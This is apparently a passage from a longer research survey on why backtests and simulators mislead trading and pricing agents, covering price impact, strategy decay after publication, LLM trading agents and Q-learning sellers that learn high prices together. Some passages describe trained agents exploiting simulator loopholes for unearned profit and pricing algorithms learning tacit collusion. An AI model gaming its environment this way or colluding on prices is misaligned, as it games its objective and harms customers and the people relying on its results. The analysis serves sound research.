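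$$0.10\% - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2\% \times \sqrt{q}$$

The table applies this to a stock with $100 million of trading a day.

| Order as a share of daily volume | Value of order | Profit in replay | Average cost of impact | Profit with impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50,000 | $50 | $15 | $35 |
| 0.25% | $250,000 | $250 | $167 | $83 |
| 0.56% | $562,500 | $563 | $563 | $0 |
| 1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,333 | −$333 |
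| 4% | $4,000,000 | $4,000 | $10,667 | −$6,667 |

In replay, every extra dollar of stock adds the same profit, so no order is too large. When the order's own effect on the price is included, the most profitable order is 0.25 percent of daily volume. An order of that size raises the price by 0.10 percent, which equals the predicted gain, so the last share bought earns nothing. Profit falls to zero at about 0.56 percent of daily volume, and an order of 1 percent loses about 0.03 percent of its value, even though the price prediction is correct in every row.

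The figures depend heavily on *Y*. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) gives its usual range as 0.5 to 1.0. At 0.5, the best order is 1 percent of daily volume, four times as large as in the example. The example also assumes that selling is free. If the impact of buying has faded by the time the agent sells, and selling has the same impact in the other direction, the example's best order shrinks to about 0.06 percent.

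### Training with a flat fee and with impact

Abbade and Costa trained the same algorithms to trade the stocks in the NASDAQ 100 index under two cost rules. The first charged a flat fee of 0.10 percent of each trade, a common simplification. The second used the Almgren–Chriss model, in which larger orders move the price further. The researchers used daily data from 2010 onward and held back a final period for testing.

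In the example above, the flat fee of 0.10 percent equals the impact cost of an order for 0.56 percent of daily volume. The fee overcharges smaller orders and undercharges larger ones, so it gives an agent no reason to keep its orders small.

The difference was clearest for TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with its default settings. PPO is another standard algorithm, and an automated search chose the settings for the "tuned" agents.

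| Agent and measure | Flat fee | With impact |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned TD3: share of portfolio traded per day | 19% | 1% |
| Untuned TD3: average order as a share of volume | 1% | 0.2% |
| Untuned TD3: average trading cost per day | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| Untuned TD3: total return in the test period | 22% | 18% |
| Tuned PPO: total return in the test period | 34% | 25% |
| Tuned TD3: total return in the test period | 24% | 30% |

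The effect on trading is large and in the expected direction, but the returns are harder to interpret. Tuned PPO beat tuned TD3 under the flat fee and lost to it under the impact model, so someone testing without impact could have picked the wrong algorithm. But each combination was backtested only once, and repeated training runs of the same algorithm often differ by several percentage points. Each agent also appears to have been tested under the same cost rule it was trained on, so the results don't show how a policy trained under one rule would do under the other. The retrained firms in the previous section have the same limitation.

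### What an impact formula leaves out

The simplest remedy for replay's flaw is a formula for price impact, which researchers can check against records of real trades, as Sato and Kanazawa did. But two formulas that agree for one order size can disagree for others. In the version of Almgren–Chriss that Abbade and Costa tested, impact is proportional to order size. If such a formula matches the square-root formula for an order of 1 percent of daily volume, it understates the impact of all smaller orders. In the example, it would put the best order at 0.5 percent of daily volume, twice the right size.

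The square-root rule has a worse problem if the simulator applies it to every small order separately and never lets the impact fade, because an agent can then profit from its own effect on the price. Suppose an agent buys 1 percent of daily volume in four equal pieces, and each piece raises the price by 0.10 percent. The price ends up 0.40 percent higher, and the agent has paid an average of 0.22 percent above the starting price. It then sells everything in one order. Under the rule, this order lowers the price by only 0.20 percent, so the agent receives an average of 0.27 percent above the starting price. It has made 0.05 percent without forecasting anything, and it can repeat the trade all day.

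A trained agent may well find this loophole. The programmer can close it by treating the four pieces as one metaorder, as researchers did when they measured the rule. A proportional rule also closes it, because four small orders then move the price exactly as far as one big order. The proportional rule can therefore be safer to train on, even though it fits the data worse.

A formula also describes the average reaction to an average trader, so it can't represent a competitor who recognizes a particular agent's habits and buys just ahead of it. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) goes beyond a formula and generates artificial order flow and prices from a few explicit rules. Its model is transparent and takes very little computation to run, but it leaves out the detailed workings of the order book.

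### Simulators with other traders in them

Another remedy is to fill the market with trading programs. *ABIDES* (2019) describes an open-source simulator in which these programs send orders to a simulated exchange, and which accounts for the time that messages and calculations take. Balch and colleagues used it to test a large order in a market of 100 simple background traders. Each trader randomly chose to buy or sell, at a price based on its own imperfect estimate of the stock's value.

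The large order bought or sold everything available within 1 percent of the best price. The researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the order and once without it, so any difference came from the order. Across 100 such pairs, the price moved and settled at a new level, whereas in replay it had drifted back. The order had changed the background traders' holdings, which altered what they would pay for another share. They also responded to the new best prices.

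The order sizes and time scales differed between the two simulators, so this comparison doesn't quite test the same order in both. Balch and colleagues thought the lasting effect was closer to existing models of impact, but they did not conclude that either method was better. They also noted that this is hard to settle because nobody can see what the price in a real market would have been without the order. A trading firm could partly address this by randomizing the size of its own orders and comparing the average outcomes for each size.

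Researchers usually judge such simulators by whether they reproduce stylized facts, statistical patterns that real markets share. For example, large price changes are more common than a normal distribution predicts, and volatile periods cluster together. *Get Real* (2019) proposes measures based on stylized facts and describes how hard it is to choose background traders whose combined behaviour reproduces them. Public data don't show who sent each order, so researchers can't simply copy the real population of traders.

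*Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (Coletta, Moulin and colleagues, 2022) tested a hand-built population of 5,000 random traders, 100 traders who traded on the stock's underlying value, 25 who followed trends, and one market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. The link between the sizes of two price changes strengthened as the time between them grew, whereas in real data it weakens. Even a population that matched real data on every such statistic might react wrongly to a new trader, since many different sets of traders could produce the same statistics.

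### Models that generate the orders

Coletta and colleagues replaced the whole population with a single neural network, which takes the recent state of the order book and generates the next order from any trader. Because the agent's orders change the book, they also change what the network generates. When a test agent spent half an hour buying 10 percent of the usual volume, the price rose by about 0.5 percent. When it bought 50 percent, the price rose by more than 1 percent. The square-root rule implies a ratio of about 2.2 between the two price increases, so the results are at least compatible with it.

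A year later, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, looked for ways to exploit this type of model. They distinguish realism in isolation, where the generated market looks right when nobody else trades in it, from interactive realism, where it also reacts properly to an outside trader. Replay is perfectly realistic in isolation but fails the interactive standard. The network did well in isolation, but a market maker with an extremely simple strategy could consistently make large profits in it. Unexpectedly, waiting limit orders also moved the price more than market orders did. The researchers repaired several of these weaknesses and suggest making the search for exploitable flaws part of training the simulator.

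Later models are much larger. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator from Microsoft Research Asia whose order model has up to about a billion parameters. The simulator reproduces many stylized facts, and the impact of test orders follows the square-root rule. Li and colleagues also used it to train an agent to buy a large number of shares within five minutes. The agent started out paying 0.06 percent more than a strategy that spreads the purchase evenly over time, and ended up paying 0.02 to 0.06 percent less.

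All of that improvement took place inside MarS. A general error in the simulated impact would mostly cancel out, because the benchmark strategy trades in the same simulator. But an error that favours one way of timing orders would affect the comparison, and even a small one could produce an advantage of a few hundredths of a percent. Li and colleagues also searched the simulated data for new factors that influence impact. Any factor they found could be a property of MarS rather than the market.

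Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M3*, trained a similar model on 31.9 billion order events from 800 Chinese stocks. They added large orders to 300-second simulations and measured an impact exponent of 0.532 for purchases and 0.524 for sales, both close to 0.5. The simulated price changes were less convincing over longer periods. Over two minutes, they were further from the real ones than those of a baseline with randomly acting traders, on one of the two measures used. The team could not compare M3 with MarS because Microsoft has not released the trained MarS model.

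An exponent near 0.5 doesn't prove that a model has learned how traders react. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with replays that contain no learned model, only a simple hand-coded price response. On AMD's stock, the replays had exponents of 0.73 to 0.81, within the range of the neural networks in the same test.

Nigmatulin and colleagues therefore ran every test order twice. The order was executed both times, but only one run included the order and its effect on the book in the model's input. The difference between the runs is the part of the impact caused by the model's reaction. They tested five generative models on five NASDAQ stocks, using metaorders of 100 pieces that made up 10 percent of the market orders while they lasted. Every model showed impact on every stock, with exponents between 0.63 and 1.21. The models had only learned to predict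 the next message in the order stream, so their sensitivity to large orders is a by-product.

The impact did not fade in any of the models after the metaorder ended. In real markets, according to the studies that Nigmatulin and colleagues cite, impact falls to about two thirds of its peak within one or two times the length of the metaorder, and to about half after ten times its length. The researchers tentatively attribute the difference to the models' short memory. One metaorder in AMD spans about 40,000 messages, while the typical model trains on 500 at a time.

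This flaw could badly mislead an agent that is scored on the market value of its holdings. If the agent places the same order for 1 percent of daily volume, but without a forecast, it pays an average of 0.13 percent above the starting price and leaves the price 0.20 percent higher. It then shows a paper profit of 0.07 percent if the impact never fades, but a loss of 0.03 percent if the impact falls by half, as it does in real markets. Training in a market where the impact never fades would therefore teach the agent to buy for no reason.

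### When replay is the better simulator

These remedies replace a real market with a partly invented one, which can lose more accuracy than it gains when the agent's orders are small. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) defends replay on these grounds. Replay is exact if the agent places no orders, and it should still be accurate if the agent's orders are small enough that they hardly affect what others do.

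In the worked example, a $1,000 order has a predicted gain of $1.00 and an impact cost of about 4 cents, so replay overstates the profit only slightly. If a tester accepts overstating the gain by a tenth, orders can be as large as 0.0056 percent of daily volume, or about $5,600. The true limit is probably higher, because Sato and Kanazawa expect impact to be proportional to size for very small orders, which would make it smaller than the square-root rule implies. The invented market in a generative simulator can easily have larger errors than this. If a crude market maker earns large profits in the simulator, its results will mislead even someone who trades a single share.

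The limit applies to the agent's total trading in one direction, not to each order. An agent that sends 1,000 buy orders of $1,000 in a day has placed a $1 million metaorder, which loses money in the example. If a firm runs the same strategy on many accounts at once, the limit applies to their combined orders. Replay also can't show profits fading over the years as other traders copy the strategy, however small the orders are.

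A good backtest can therefore be reliable for a person with a few thousand dollars and worthless for a large fund, even if both use the same policy. Abbade and Costa's untuned TD3 agent traded on the scale of a large fund. Its costs were $200,000 a day at a fee of 0.10 percent, so it traded about $200 million of stock daily.

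## Trading strategies that lose profit once others use them

A trading strategy can lose its profit when other people start using it, even if the original trader's orders are too small to move the price. Suppose a signal correctly predicts that a $100 stock will trade at $101 in a month, so buying now makes $1 a share. If other investors act on the same signal first and push the price up to $100.60, the trader makes only 40 cents a share. Traders call this arbitraging the profit away.

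When academics publish a trading strategy in a journal, the publication date lets economists compare its returns before and after it became public. The comparison is hard to interpret because a strategy that only looked good by luck will also do worse later.

### How researchers find a predictor

A return predictor is a fact about a company, such as its debts relative to its assets, that helps to forecast how its stock will do compared with other stocks. The usual test works like this:

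1. At the start of a month, rank all stocks by the predictor.
2. Buy the fifth of the stocks with the best forecasts and sell short the fifth with the worst. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.)
3. At the end of the month, record what the two positions earned together. Movements of the whole market mostly cancel out.
4. Repeat this for every month in the data and divide the average return by its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved it. The result is the t-statistic, and researchers usually want it to be at least 2.

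Suppose a method for ranking companies is backtested on data from 1970 to 1995. Most investors in that period were probably not using the method, or there would have been less profit to find. The backtest therefore estimates what one investor using it would have earned while others traded as they had before. An investor who learns the method from the published paper in 1998 has to trade against others who have also read it.

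The estimate can also be too high because of luck. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios for t-statistics above 2. If none of the ratios predicted anything, chance alone would still produce about 1,300 t-statistics above 2 or below −2 on average. Choosing a strategy because it fits chance patterns in past data is called overfitting, and the expected profit disappears in new data whether or not anyone else uses the strategy.

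### Returns before and after publication

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate profits that were luck in the original data from profits lost to competition. McLean and Pontiff rebuilt 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 published studies and tracked each one through three periods: the years the original study covered, the gap between those years and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication, up to 2013. The dollar column below assumes an investor buys $1 million of stock and sells another $1 million short.

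| Period | Average monthly return | Monthly profit | Decline from the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.582% | $5,820 | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.432% | $4,320 | 26% |
| After publication | 0.245% | $2,450 | 58% |

The middle row shows the strategy's profit in new conditions against rivals who mostly haven't changed their behaviour. Chance patterns in the old data don't recur in new data, so any profit that came from luck should be gone by then. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute the 26 percent drop to luck and the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who had learned about the strategy. As McLean told Fortune (2012), these investors' trades bring prices closer to what the companies are worth, which leaves less profit for anyone using the strategy.

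Some investors read drafts of papers or hear about them at conferences, and trading in the relevant stocks had picked up before publication. Luck should therefore account for at most 26 percent, and informed trading for at least 32 points.

The split is much less certain than the two numbers make it look. Given McLean and Pontiff's standard errors, the decline before publication could plausibly be anything from zero to about half the original return. Simple averages of the returns, without their regression, give declines of 31 and 55 percent. Their May 2013 draft used 82 predictors and put the declines at about 10 and 35 percent. Every version shows a larger decline after publication, and in the final one the difference between the two declines is statistically significant (p = 0.024).

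Trading also became cheaper over these decades and hedge funds grew, which could have reduced profits even without publication. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing strategies within the same month, when some were already public and others were not. The declines were then 31 and 53 percent, so the part they attribute to publication fell from 32 percentage points to about 22.

The paper's best evidence that traders caused the drop in profit comes from short selling. If investors follow a published strategy, they should short the stocks it ranks worst. In the original samples, the share of stock sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher for those stocks than for the ones ranked best. After publication the difference was about three times as large, which luck in the original research wouldn't cause.

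Profits also fell more for strategies that had earned more in the original sample, and stayed higher for strategies that relied on stocks that are risky or expensive to trade. Competition would keep profits higher in those stocks, because traders avoid them. The larger fall for the most profitable strategies is weaker evidence of competition, because strategies with the highest past returns also tend to be the luckiest, and their profits would tend to fall anyway.

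### Strategies that nobody published

Chen and colleagues compared strategies that had passed peer review with strategies they found by searching accounting ratios. In both groups, about half of the predictability remained after the original sample. This casts doubt on the idea that publication causes the decline, because if journal readers were removing the profits, the published strategies should have lost more.

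There are two plausible ways competition could still have contributed to the decline. Many of the 29,000 ratios must rank companies in much the same order as some published predictor, so people trading on the published one would reduce the profits from both. Investment funds can also search accounting data themselves before any academic publishes a result. If they do, the publication date is a poor marker of when competition began.

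Chen and colleagues also find that about half of the returns remained when the original research explained them as a reward for risk. Publicity shouldn't remove such a reward, since investors who dislike a risk will still dislike it after reading about it. The simplest explanation for the drop is that luck inflated those results too, or that the returns weren't a reward for risk.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a study on fund manager CFM's website, looks for features that predict which strategies will decline most. The year of publication alone explains 30 percent of the variation in decline, with each later year adding about five percentage points. Both overfitting and copying could explain this, because researchers may have searched harder in later years and funds may have copied them faster. The other important features suggest overfitting. For example, strategies that take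 more calculation steps tend to decline more, as one would expect if researchers kept adding steps until the backtest looked good.

### The same strategies outside the United States

In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) tested 241 strategies in 39 stock markets and found that profits reliably declined after publication only in the United States. This seems to seriously weaken the view that competition removes the profits, since investors everywhere can read the same journals.

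The table gives average monthly returns for portfolios that weight every stock equally. The ranges cover different groups of foreign markets and different ways of combining them.

| Period | United States | Foreign markets |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.74% | 0.37–0.48% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.47% | 0.44–0.60% |
| After publication | 0.29% | 0.42–0.56% |

Researchers discovered most of these strategies in American data, so luck would have inflated the American returns but not the foreign ones. If luck were the only cause, American returns would drop to roughly the foreign level once the sample ended, and foreign returns would stay the same. This is what happened between the end of the sample and publication. But luck doesn't explain why American returns kept falling after publication and ended up below the foreign ones. Something specific to the United States happened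 around publication, and trading by informed investors is the obvious candidate.

So the foreign results support McLean and Pontiff's split fairly well.

 

Jacobs and Müller go further and attribute most of the American decline, including the part before publication, to informed trading. They point out that after the original sample periods, the strategies' foreign returns were still about two thirds of the original American returns, even though no researcher had selected the strategies for their foreign returns. Luck could therefore explain up to a third of the original American returns, which is close to McLean and Pontiff's figure of 26 percent.

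Surprisingly, traders didn't remove the foreign profits too. Jacobs and Müller suspect that barriers to investing across borders stopped them. To test for simpler obstacles, they compared strategies that had earned similar, high returns at home and abroad, using only companies larger than the median on the New York Stock Exchange. In this comparison, with companies weighted equally, returns fell by 76 to 82 percent in the United States and by 25 to 38 percent in the main foreign markets. Foreign profits seem to shrink somewhat when they are large and easy to collect, although most of the foreign declines were too uncertain to rule out chance.

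The best evidence on the other side comes from a 2018 study by Linnainmaa and Roberts, as described by Jacobs and Müller. They tested 36 accounting-based strategies on years before and after the original samples, and returns in both periods were about 60 percent lower than in those samples. Traders in the earlier years could not have learned the strategies from papers published decades later. Markets may have differed in other ways then, but for these strategies luck looks like a much bigger factor than 26 percent.

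### August 2007

Investors who follow the same published research also hold the same stocks. McLean and Pontiff found that before a strategy was published, its returns moved with those of other unpublished strategies and were unrelated to those of published ones. After publication, the pattern reversed. A likely reason is that the same funds trade many published strategies, so the returns of those strategies move together when the funds add or withdraw money.

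Using the same strategy as other funds is dangerous for funds that borrow. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, owns $400 million of stock and has sold another $400 million short. Another fund with the same positions needs cash and closes some of them, which pushes the stocks they own down by 1 percent and the stocks they have shorted up by 1 percent. The first fund loses $8 million without making a trade. To bring each side back to its usual four times the fund's own money, it has to sell $28 million of the stocks it owns and buy back $36 million of those it has shorted. Those trades push prices further in the same direction, and the next fund with these positions has to do the same.

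In the week of 6 August 2007, a number of quantitative hedge funds, which pick stocks by formula, suffered unprecedented losses, probably because many of them used similar strategies. Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the events by simulating portfolios based on five common stock-picking measures. They found signs that funds had begun closing positions based on such measures in July. They date one burst of selling to 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one to 6 August, from the market's opening until 1:00 p.m.

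Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker's strategy, which made money before and after that week but lost heavily during it. They infer that real market makers began withdrawing from the market on 8 August, which would have left fewer buyers for what the funds were selling.

This evidence is indirect, because simulated portfolios can't show which funds sold or why. But overfitting is a poor explanation for the losses, because overfitted strategies earn about nothing on average and there is no reason for many of them to fail in the same few days.

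Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, we wouldn't expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe. Large price changes are more common than that distribution implies, but an error this big suggests that the risk estimates came from a period when fewer funds held the same positions. A backtest that leaves out imitators can therefore understate a strategy's risk as well as overstate its profit.

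### Language models as traders

Some newer trading agents use a language model to read news, company filings and prices and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. Developers have usually tested these agents only briefly. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) list a test of three months on three stocks for one agent, and tests of six months on five or six stocks for two others, FinMem and FinAgent. They retested FinMem and FinAgent using FINSABER, a backtesting system they built.

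The researchers began with October 2022 to April 2023, a period in which the agents had appeared to perform well. The table shows total returns for FinMem, run with two OpenAI models.

| Stock | Buying and holding | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem with GPT-4o mini | FinMem with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20% | 62% | 20% | 5% |
| Netflix | 43% | 36% | 33% | 16% |
| Amazon | −13% | 5% | 3% | −20% |
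| Microsoft | 21% | 23% | −7% | 13% |
| Average | 8% | 32% | 12% | 4% |

The recorded prices are the same in every column, so competition can't explain why the retests did worse than the original. Different models or settings, or ordinary variation between runs, could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a result that changes this much on the same stocks and dates is a weak basis for expecting profits elsewhere.

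The choice of stocks also matters, because a test that includes only today's successful companies, such as Tesla and Amazon, leaves out the ones that failed. Li and colleagues therefore extended the test to 2004–2024 and chose from companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later disappeared from the market. With randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding returned 6.7 percent a year, FinAgent 4.5 percent and FinMem slightly less than zero. ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method much older than language models, returned 6.9 percent.

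FinAgent did better with stocks that had recently risen, returning 14.0 percent a year against 9.9 percent for buying and holding. But its Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the volatility, was 0.10, against 0.38 for buying and holding. After accounting for the part of the return that came from the overall market, Li and colleagues could not distinguish either agent's skill from zero.

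They also conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The evidence for the second claim is weak because they count a year as falling only if the S&P 500 lost at least 20 percent, and 2008 appears to be the only such year in the period. The index narrowly missed the threshold in 2022.

FINSABER is good at exposing results that depend on a lucky choice of stocks and dates. It can't measure what happens when other people start using the same agent, because almost all of its recorded prices predate such agents. Those prices reflect trades by earlier investors who read the same news, which may be why the agents found so little profit. But such trades also affected prices in the six-month test, so they can't explain why the agents looked better there.

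### Knowing how the story ends

A language model can also do well in a backtest because its training data covers events after the simulated date. Suppose an agent has to decide in January 2023 whether to buy Tesla, whose stock roughly doubled that year. The tester gives it only earlier news. If the model's training data includes articles from 2024, it may still have learned that the stock rose, and that information is hard to remove. Researchers who study ordinary predictors can avoid this problem by using only financial accounts that companies had published by the simulated date.

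Li and colleagues didn't remove this advantage. OpenAI released both models in 2024, after the test period ended, so any part of the twenty years could have been in their training data. Li and colleagues argue that such knowledge could only have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing. This is a good argument against the claim that the agents beat the market, but it doesn't show how much of any profit came from memory, or how much lower returns would be on days not covered by the training data.

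The 2008 results suggest that the agents made little use of their training data about that year's crash. Any recent model was trained on many accounts of it, yet FinMem's Sharpe ratio in falling markets was −0.97, far worse than the −0.28 from buying and holding. An agent given one stock and a few days of news may never connect them with the crash. A tester could check for memorization directly by running the same backtest with real names and dates, then with invented ones. If the profit falls with the invented ones, the agent was probably relying on memorized data, although real names also carry legitimate information about a company's business.

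A trading agent's returns can fall after its release because the model remembers the market data it was trained on and has no such memory of later months. Its users may mistake this for competition from other people trading on it. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to test a newer model whose training data includes the disappointing months. If the newer model makes a profit in those months but none in the months after its training data ends, memory is the better explanation.

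### What live trading can settle

An agent trading on live prices cannot have read about future events. It also trades alongside today's investors, including other AI agents. But a few months of live trading provide very little evidence of skill.

If eight agents with no skill trade aggressively enough for their returns to have a volatility of 40 percent a year, their returns over three months will have a standard deviation of 20 percent. If their results are independent, the best of the eight will on average finish 28 percent up and the worst 28 percent down. A ranking of eight models after three months could therefore show large differences that are due entirely to luck. Even an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good, would typically need about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

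A poor result in live trading isn't enough to show why a strategy failed. The strategy may never have worked, the agent may have lost the benefit of its memory, or other investors may have traded on the same strategy first. Testing whether imitation is the cause requires varying the number of people who use the strategy. Shared use could matter a lot for language models, because thousands of people can run the same agent on the same model, and it may give many of them the same advice on the same morning.

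Developers with a set of promising agents could publish a randomly chosen half of them and trade small sums with all of them. Luck and memory would affect both halves equally, but only the published half would attract imitators, so any extra decline in that half's profits would measure the effect of competition. The test would need many agents and a long time. McLean and Pontiff studied 97 strategies, with an average of 13 years of returns after publication, and economists still disagree about how much of the decline came from competition.

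## Pricing algorithms trained against one rival

An agent trained in a simulator against the same competitor every time can still be badly prepared for the real market. Economists ran into this problem while studying whether pricing programs can learn to collude, which means keeping prices above the competitive level instead of undercutting each other. Two programs trained together often end up charging high prices, but when one of them is paired with a rival trained separately, prices fall most of the way back to the competitive level.

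Unlike the models in Arena, these programs can't email each other, and most of them see only prices and their own profits.

### How a Q-learning seller works

Much of the current research started with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's simulated market, two sellers set prices at the same time, round after round. If we read the model's prices as dollars, each product costs $1.00 to supply. The products differ slightly, so a seller who charges a little more loses only some customers. In the equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge about $1.47, which is the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about $1.92. The sellers choose from 15 prices between $1.43 and $1.97.

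Each seller uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that stores everything it has learned in a table. The table has a row for each pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the last round, which makes 225 rows, and a column for each of the 15 prices the seller could charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the seller updates one cell:

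$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here *s* is the pair of prices from the last round, *p* the price the seller chose, π the profit it made, and *s′* the new pair of prices. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, 0.95, makes profit count 5 percent less for each round of delay. Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the seller earns 0.32, and the best cell in the next row holds 6.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03.

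A seller that always picked the highest number in its row would never test the other numbers, so it sometimes explores by charging a random price. In the main experiment, it explores in every round at first, in about two thirds of rounds after 100,000, and in about 2 percent after a million.

Under certain conditions, Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single learner in an unchanging environment. That guarantee doesn't extend to two sellers who are both learning, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

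### Two sellers that learn to charge more

Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until neither seller's preferred price had changed in any row for 100,000 rounds. They then measured the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent. In the main experiment it was 85 percent, which works out at about 32 cents per potential customer, compared with 22 cents under competition and 34 cents under monopoly. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

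High profits alone don't prove collusion, because a seller might charge too much only for lack of having learned that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging $1.78, the other seller dropped to about $1.54 in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. When the sellers gave future profit much less weight, so that a later price war was hardly a deterrent, the profit gain fell as low as 16 percent. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting.

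### A rival that trained elsewhere

All of those results came from sellers facing the rival they had trained with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested what happens when the rival changes. They used almost the same market, with 20 prices instead of 15, and trained 250 pairs of sellers at each of eight cost levels. In training, the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 across cost levels.

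They then froze the tables, so the sellers could act but no longer learn, and paired sellers from different training runs. When the two runs differed only in their random numbers, the new pairs on average played the competitive equilibrium, and more rounds didn't restore the high prices. When the new rival had a different cost, the profit gain fell by 72 percent on average. The researchers had set demand so that the attainable profits were the same at every cost level, so a less profitable market can't explain the drop.

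In the first of these tests, the sellers had the same costs, customers and learning algorithm as before, so the change of rival must have caused the breakdown. Few of the other cases in this report isolate the cause as clearly.

The sellers had overfitted to accidents in their training partners' learning, much as a trading strategy can overfit to accidents in past data. Many different strategies can support the same high price, and which one a pair learns depends on the prices it happens to try. Suppose two pairs have both settled at $1.78. After a cut to $1.62, the first pair might return to $1.78 through $1.54 and then $1.66, and the second through $1.47 and then $1.70. If a seller from one pair is matched with a seller from the other, they soon reach a combination of prices that neither saw late in training. Their tables still have entries for it, but those may date from early rounds,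 when each seller's old rival was charging random prices.

Eschenbaum and colleagues illustrate this by combining one seller from each of two pairs that had settled on the same high price. The new pair could reach several outcomes, depending on its starting prices, but none of them was the old price.

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test in the original market with 1,024 trained pairs and 2,000 random rematches. They measured prices instead of profits, again with 0 as the competitive level and 100 percent as the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had also rematched their sellers, but let them keep learning.

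| | Measure | With training partner | With new rival | After further learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Profit | 85% | about 20% at first | somewhat below 85% |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Profit | 70–87% | about 0% | relatively high |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Price | 67% | 13% | not tested |

The first and third rows agree better than they seem to. If both sellers charge the same price, 67 percent on the price measure corresponds to about 86 percent on the profit measure, and 13 percent corresponds to about 22 percent.

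The first section divided performance losses into those that occur while rivals carry on as before and those that occur once rivals react. Here the whole loss is of the first kind, because the rival's strategy is frozen and can't adapt to the agent. When both sellers can adapt, their profits rise again, so the new rival's reactions do less harm than its unfamiliar behavior.

### Sellers that ignore their rival

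Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a way to make the high prices carry over to new rivals. They let each seller see only its own last price, not its rival's, which leaves far fewer possible strategies. Sellers then learned high prices in only part of the cost range, mainly at higher costs, but where they did, their profits against new rivals were almost the same as in training.

Once its table is frozen, a seller that never looks at its rival's price will charge the same sequence of prices against any rival, and only its own starting price can change that sequence. In tests with random starting prices, most pairs still ended up in the same place.

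It also leaves the seller open to undercutting. In the original market, two sellers who both charge $1.78 earn about 32 cents per potential customer. If one of them stays at $1.78 whatever happens, the other can cut to $1.61 and earn about 36 cents in every round, while the first seller's profit drops to 23 cents. These high prices last against a new rival only if it is equally blind or has no interest in undercutting. They aren't collusion as Calvano and colleagues define it, because nobody punishes a price cut.

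Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that firms could collude by coordinating how they design their algorithms, even if each firm trains its own, and that regulators should look for this. This is plausible, but each firm would have to trust the others not to install something that watches prices. Another remedy for overfitting is to train against many different rivals, which the next section discusses for Go.

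### Whether the sellers really punish each other

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also question the evidence for punishment. When they forced a seller to cut its price for one round, they got the same result as Calvano and colleagues. The rival cut its price too, both prices recovered, and the forced cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. But when they forced a seller to *raise* its price, the rival usually cut its price in the same way. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 possible price combinations eventually led back to the same prices. Prices in these pairs would recover after any disturbance, so the recovery doesn't show that the sellers recognize undercutting.

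Calvano and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further, which would be odd in a system that was only drifting back to its resting point. But a seller's table can move it from any price to any other on the way back, so the deeper cut isn't necessarily a threat.

The two teams also disagree about how much an opponent can exploit a trained seller. Calvano and colleagues thought there was very little scope for this, however smart the opponent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible response to each frozen partner and found that it would raise a seller's profit by 17.5 percent on average. They read the earlier calculation as checking whether a seller could gain by changing its price once and then going back to its old policy. A longer series of changes can raise profit even when no single change does.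 In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the average gain was smaller, at 10.4 percent.

These high prices seem to last because neither seller tries the strategy that would beat the other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives compatible theoretical conditions under which Q-learning sellers lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. A new competitor that is still experimenting could find the better strategy.

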